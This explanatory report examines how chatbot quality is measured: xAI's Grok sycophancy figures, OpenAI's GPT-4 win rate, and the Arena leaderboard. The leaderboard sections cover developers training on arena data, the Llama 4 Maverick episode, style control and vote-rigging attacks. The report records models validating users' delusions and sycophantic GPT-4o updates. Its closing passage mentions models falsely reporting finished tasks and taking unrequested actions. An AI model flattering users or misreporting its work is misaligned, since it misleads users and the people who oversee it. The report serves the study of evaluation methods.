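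The sycophancy rate roughly tripled, but the two models' figures aren't perfectly comparable. The Grok 4 figures in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) come from the version for business customers, with added instructions to avoid sycophancy. xAI tested Grok 4.1 with the instructions it used in the live product, which may have differed. The Grok 4 card also defines sycophancy as the relative change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer, and the newer card does not repeat that definition.

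xAI's later audit supports the finding, because it put both models through the same kind of test. Grok 4.1 validated users' delusions in 8% of the relevant scenarios, compared with 4% for Grok 4. Its successor, Grok 4.20, did so in 2%, which xAI links to better training against sycophancy. On another test, Grok 4.20 improved less. The researchers took questions from real conversations, such as one about UFO sightings, and gave the model two versions in which the user held opposite beliefs. Grok 4.20's answers differed substantially in 35% of pairs, about the same as Grok 4's 36%.

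The Decoder suggests that the push for emotional intelligence may have made Grok 4.1 more eager to please. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in April 2025 makes this plausible, because users had also liked that model in A/B tests. But Grok 4.1 differed from Grok 4 in many ways, and xAI published no experiment that isolates the cause.

Agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs probably doesn't explain much of the win rate either. Suppose one prompt in ten includes a mistaken belief, and Grok 4.1 agrees with it 16 percentage points more often than Grok 4 did. That difference would affect 1.6% of all comparisons. If judges picked the agreeable answer in all of those comparisons instead of half, the win rate would rise by 0.8 percentage points. Broader kinds of flattery, such as praise and reassurance, could add more because they fit into many more conversations, but the sycophancy test does not measure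 them.

### GPT-4 and later releases

OpenAI had published a similar figure two and a half years earlier, with far more detail. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (Achiam, Adler and colleagues, 2023) describes a test on 5,214 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT or OpenAI's API. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each generated one response to every prompt, and human labellers judged which was closer to what the user would have wanted. The labellers preferred GPT-4's response on 70.2% of the prompts.

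If the prompts are independent, the margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points either way. GPT-4's lead equals 149 Elo points. This doesn't show that GPT-4 was a bigger step forward than Grok 4.1, because the two tests had different opponents, prompts and possibly judges. Some of the reward in GPT-4's training came from a language model that graded whether the chatbot refused when it should. But people judged this comparison, so GPT-4 could not have won simply by learning to score well with an automatic judge.

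The table works as a checklist for reporting a win rate, with what each company disclosed.

| What readers need to know | GPT-4 | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Human labellers, not the users themselves | Unknown |
| Number of comparisons | 5,214 prompts | Unknown |
| Number of judges, and votes from each | Unknown | Unknown |
| Opponent | GPT-3.5, exact version unclear | "Previous production model" |
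| Version tested | GPT-4 | Early builds, which ones unclear |
| Source of prompts | ChatGPT and the API | Live traffic |
| Prompts left out | Sensitive or disallowed content, short prompts, very common prompts | Unknown |
| Results by kind of prompt | None | None |
| Blind judging | Yes | Yes |
| Random order | Yes | Unknown |
| Wins, losses and ties | Win rate only | Win rate only |
| Margin of error | None | None |
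| Length of answers | Unknown | Unknown |
| Repeat after some weeks | None | None |
| Separate safety results | Yes | Yes, in the model card |

OpenAI's figure does not cover all real traffic. It excludes greetings and other common requests, which may make up a large share of that traffic and on which the two models might have tied. Excluding them probably made the difference between the models easier to see. OpenAI measured behaviour on disallowed requests separately, and reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to them.

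Companies still published win rates over their own predecessors in 2026, often for narrower tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that human raters preferred GPT-5.4's slide presentations to GPT-5.2's 68.0% of the time, and attributes this to better design, more visual variety and better use of generated images. A win rate for one task is easier to interpret than one for all traffic because the mix of prompts can change less, and readers can't mistake it for a rating of the whole model.

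Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* reports that users of the company's coding tool, Claude Code, preferred the new model to Sonnet 4.5 "roughly 70% of the time" in early testing. This figure is less precise than xAI's but more informative in one respect, because Anthropic says that users made the choice. Coders can also see whether the program works, so their preferences should depend less on tone than those of people using a chatbot for conversation.

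Another approach is to count errors instead of preferences. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant on conversations that users had flagged for factual mistakes and found 37.3% fewer inaccuracies, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. This makes good use of users' complaints, and a pleasant tone can't improve the score. But the choice of conversations may favour the new model. If the old model made the flagged mistakes, its original answers are all known failures, and it might do better on a second try. Generating new answers from both models would make the comparison fairer.

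xAI also published an error count for Grok 4.1. On a sample of real questions seeking information, the share of claims with errors fell from 12.09% to 4.22%, TechRepublic reports. The comparison was between the versions of Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 that answer immediately, both with web search. So the new model could be more accurate when it looked things up and still be more willing to accept a user's wrong suggestion.

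By August 2026, xAI was relying on tests of coding, office work, factual accuracy and safety to compare new models with old ones. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* compares the model with Grok 4.5 in these areas but includes no test of which one users prefer. The card gives Grok 4.6 a sycophancy rate of 0.04% and a dishonesty rate of 1.90%. These rates can't be compared with the 2025 figures, because xAI had switched to its own sycophancy test and no longer counted obvious role-play as lying.

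## Public voting sites as test and as training source

AI companies also compare their chatbots with rivals' on a public website where anyone can question two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena. Developers treat its ranking as an independent test, but they can also train on visitors' prompts, or enter many versions of a model and release the one voters like best. The ranking becomes a less reliable guide to how well a model serves their own users as they do this more.

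### How the ranking works

A visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two models, labelled A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A or B, calling a tie or rejecting both answers. The site chooses the two models and hides their names until after the vote so that a famous name can't sway the voter (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026).

The site then fits ratings for all the chatbots at once. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as using the same loss that trains a reward model, except that each chatbot gets a single number for all its answers. A tie counts as one win for each side. Two chatbots that were never matched against each other can still be compared through opponents they share.

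Such indirect comparisons work only if the prompts stay similar, and on this site they change. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though the site's code listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps the rating it earned on old prompts. In their simulation of four models with a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking. Arena has promised to mark retired models clearly.

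### Who votes, and on what

In early 2024, when the site had about 240,000 votes, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that visitors' choices agreed well with those of expert raters. But the visitors aren't a cross-section of the public. Singh and colleagues write that software developers are overrepresented, which could explain the many puzzles and maths problems among the prompts. One released set of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none that mentioned Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which ruled out questions about a long report. Non-English prompts rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

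Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reports in *$100M in eight months* that by mid-2026 the site had more than 10 million monthly visitors and had collected 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, or one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Meta AI's users gave a heart to only one reply in a thousand, but many people visit Arena to vote.

Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were also judging billions of dollars of investment by the ranking's scores. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major AI lab uses the ranking. In October 2026 investors valued the company that runs it at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

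### How the test becomes training data

The site has to send a visitor's prompt to the model to get an answer, so a developer that runs the model on its own servers receives every prompt its model answers. If another company hosts the model, the developer must rely on public data or ask the site for 20% of the battles involving its models, including the votes. Arena has also sold AI developers detailed analyses based on visitors' feedback since September 2025, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

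A developer collects more prompts if it enters more models or if the site picks its models more often. When Cohere, the company behind much of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, increased its test models from one to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In early 2025, a single Google or OpenAI model could take part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for a model from the startup Reka. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%.

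Arena replied that the paper had undercounted open models by leaving out those with downloadable weights, and that their true share was 40.9%. The published paper does count them, giving 29.7% to open-weight models and 8.9% to fully open-source ones. The total of 38.6% is close to Arena's figure. Arena also acknowledges that it shows the best models more often, to give visitors a better experience. The charge of unequal access therefore stands, though there is a reason for the inequality other than favouring particular companies.

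Recent prompts are useful partly because people submit them again. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. To measure the potential value of arena data, the team fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. The copies were trained for the same number of steps and differed only in the share of examples taken from the site. The remaining examples came from Cohere's own collection, which covers instruction-following, languages, maths and code.

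GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from the site. The team also gave the copies MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

| Share of training examples from the site | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

In Elo terms, the copy with the most arena data scored about 200 points higher than the copy with none, and three quarters of that gain came with the first 30%. Singh and colleagues call the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% a relative gain of 112%.

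Arena correctly objects that a language model judged this test on a fixed set of prompts, so it doesn't show what the site's voters would have chosen. The paper had already cited a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard scores and the site's ranking, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on this kind of prompt. Meta's heart-prediction score likewise became less accurate once the company trained on it. The experiment shows that training on arena data helps a great deal with arena prompts, but it doesn't show how many places a model would climb in the ranking.

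The flat MMLU scores are weaker evidence of overfitting than the paper suggests. A model could get better at every kind of open-ended request without answering more factual questions correctly. Testing the three copies on chat prompts from a different source would have shown whether the improvement carried over.

### Testing many versions in private

Developers can enter unreleased models under code names. From January to March 2025, the team collected random battles and asked the hidden models which company had made them. They attributed 27 models to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google, and found none from academic labs. These counts are approximate because a model can name the wrong maker.

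The site publishes results only for models that the public can use. A developer can therefore test many versions, release the one that scores best, and never reveal the other scores. Singh and colleagues call this an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena does not dispute that developers could do this. It replied that it had published its rules in March 2024, that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025 alone. So the policy wasn't secret, though smaller developers may not have realised how much it allowed. The later conference version of their paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, still describes the testing as undisclosed.

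The two sides disagree most about how much this helps. In one passage, the paper reports that testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation; in another, it reports that testing 20 raised it by about 50. Arena points out that such numbers depend on how different the researchers made the simulated versions. Arena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and this gain shrinks toward zero as new votes come in.

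Arena's figure seems to measure only luck. If 50 equally good models each have 3,000 evenly matched battles without ties, the luckiest will score about 14 points too high on average, and further votes will correct this. But versions of a model usually differ in how well they please voters. If the true scores of a developer's 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best will be about 40 points above the average version, and more votes won't remove that lead. Arena regards this as a benefit because the site has helped the developer find its best model. The benefit depends on how closely the voters' taste matches what other people need.

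Cohere also tried the practice on the live site. It entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena says the identical copies' scores agree within their margins of error, which were about 20 points either way. This is correct, so the result doesn't indicate a faulty rating system. But it does show that a difference of a place or two in the ranking can mean very little, and that a developer allowed to keep the better score can gain those places without improving its model.

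In response to the criticism, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. This addresses the chance that a version scored well by luck, but not the developer's ability to choose a version for its appeal to voters.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download in April 2025. Meta's launch announcement, which Willison reproduces, credited "an experimental chat version" with a score of 1417 on LMArena. The downloadable version was a different model. After LMArena added it to the ranking, it stood in 32nd place on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

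In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters. The site published more than 2,000 of that version's battles and tightened its rules. In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules had not specifically forbidden customised models and that the model's name included the word "experimental". But Meta did not say that the result didn't apply to the model it was giving away. Yann LeCun later told the Financial Times, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the results "were fudged a little bit". The team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

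The episode is the clearest public evidence that a developer can move a model a long way up the ranking by optimising for voters. The Decoder cautions that many models have almost the same score, so the number of places somewhat exaggerates the change. The ranks also can't show whether the experimental version gave better answers or only more attractive ones. Meta released a different model, which suggests that it did not consider the experimental version the best for general use, though cost or timing could also have influenced the decision.

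### What style control changes

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or has more headings, bold text and bullet points. Style control tries to separate this from the rest of the model's appeal by adding a term for style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A over B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) + β × d )

Here r is a model's rating, d is the difference in style between the two answers, such as how much longer A's answer is, and β is the effect of that difference on votes. The calculation can estimate β together with the ratings because each model's answers are longer in some battles than in others, and its opponents include both wordy and brief models.

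Suppose model A beats model B in 64% of battles, a lead of 100 Elo points, and voters' preference for longer answers accounts for 60 of those points. With style control, A leads by 40 points, so it would win about 56% of battles if both models wrote in the same style.

Style control can overcorrect. A longer answer sometimes wins because it includes a step the other one left out, and the formula can't distinguish useful length from padding. It also adjusts only for what a program can count, so a developer can still gain votes through warmth, jokes or flattery. Style control changes the published ratings but not the votes, so a developer that trains on the raw votes will still teach its chatbot to be wordy if voters reward that.

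### Votes cast to move the ranking

False votes can corrupt the ranking as well as a model trained on them. The simplest attack is to vote for one model whenever it appears. Min and colleagues call this inefficient because the site has more than 190 models, and each appears in only about 1% of battles. They cite an earlier study by Huang and colleagues, in which moving a model up one place took more than 10,000 interactions near the bottom of the ranking and more than 20,000 near the top.

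Min and colleagues found an attack that needs far fewer votes. Because the site calculates all the ratings together, a vote between two other models also slightly changes the relative position of the model being promoted. In simulations based on 1.7 million real votes, a few hundred dishonest votes were enough to improve a model's rank. In a longer run, the attack raised a small Microsoft model, Phi-3-small, by 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes raised it by one. The researchers told the site about the weakness in September 2024 and ran their tests offline to avoid distorting the real ranking.

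These attacks depend on recognising the anonymous models. Huang and colleagues showed that hostile voters could recognise them well enough to target their votes. Min and colleagues' attack requires telling all the models apart, which is harder than spotting one, and wrong guesses make it less effective. Even ordinary visitors sometimes guess correctly. In April 2024, many suspected that an entry called gpt2-chatbot came from OpenAI, and a leaked error message confirmed it about a week later, as Willison recorded. The developer of a hidden model does not have to guess, because the site gives it the code name.

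The site already limits the number of votes from one internet address, uses a test to block bots, looks for unusual voting patterns, and discards votes when an answer gives away the model's name. Min and colleagues think that daily limits per address could effectively stop an attack that needs 10,000 votes. The limits give less protection when a few hundred votes are enough, since an attacker can spread those over several days or addresses. The team tested several other defences and concluded that the site needed stronger ones.

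The ratings of newly listed models are probably the easiest to manipulate. If a model has won exactly half of 2,000 battles against equal opponents, another 200 wins from dishonest votes would raise its win rate to 54.5% and its rating by about 32 points, regardless of how many votes the site has collected for other models. None of these studies shows that anyone has manipulated the live ranking on this scale. Singh and colleagues could not check for it because the site removes suspicious votes from the data it releases.

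### When arena votes predict what a product's users will like

A lead in the ranking is most informative when the developer has neither trained on arena data nor used the votes to choose a version, because it then reflects how the model does with people it wasn't built to please. After heavy optimisation, as with the experimental Maverick, a lead may reflect only how well the developer has learned what voters like.

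The product's users also need to ask for things similar to what the site's voters ask for. In December 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the next model by about 196 points on WebDev Arena, where people compare working web pages (Willison posted the scores). That lead implies winning about three battles in four. Yet on the same team's main ranking in April 2025, The Decoder found Claude 3.5 Sonnet below the older Qwen 2.5. The main ranking would have badly misled a company choosing a model for programmers.

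Specialised sites reduce this problem by recruiting voters suited to their subject. *DSArena* (2026) describes Copilot Arena, which compares code suggestions inside programmers' own editors, and SciArena, which covers questions about scientific literature. On DSArena itself, people judge complete data analyses and give reasons for their votes. A company can also look only at the arena categories and languages that resemble its own traffic, though this leaves fewer votes and wider margins of error.

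*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and argues that preference rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, rather than how models perform in long and consequential tasks. That claim is too sweeping for votes on web pages, which voters can try out before choosing. It better describes votes on medical advice or historical facts, which few people will check before voting.

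Voters also don't have to keep using the model they choose. OpenAI's late March 2025 update to GPT-4o reached second place on LMArena, Willison noted at the time. The update was probably the version called GG, which Sam Altman later counted among the sycophantic ones. A single vote can't predict whether someone who enjoys a flattering model in one side-by-side comparison would tire of the praise or come to depend on it after talking to the model every day.

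A rating also measures a model only relative to its rivals. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues, based on votes on unchanged models, that people's standards rise over time. If they do, a model can keep its lead over a rival while satisfying fewer and fewer users.

Companies could check how well Arena votes predict their own results. For each past release, they would compare its lead over the previous version on Arena with the change in an A/B test on their own users. Meta made a similar comparison for ten earlier chatbots, using its heart-prediction score. The A/B test would need to measure more than approval; otherwise, the results could match simply because voters and users both favor charm.

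Arena has begun to measure some problems that votes don't capture. In October 2026 it introduced an alignment ranking, which according to IT之家 assesses whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely report that they have finished a task. A voter comparing two confident answers could easily overlook a false report that a task is finished.
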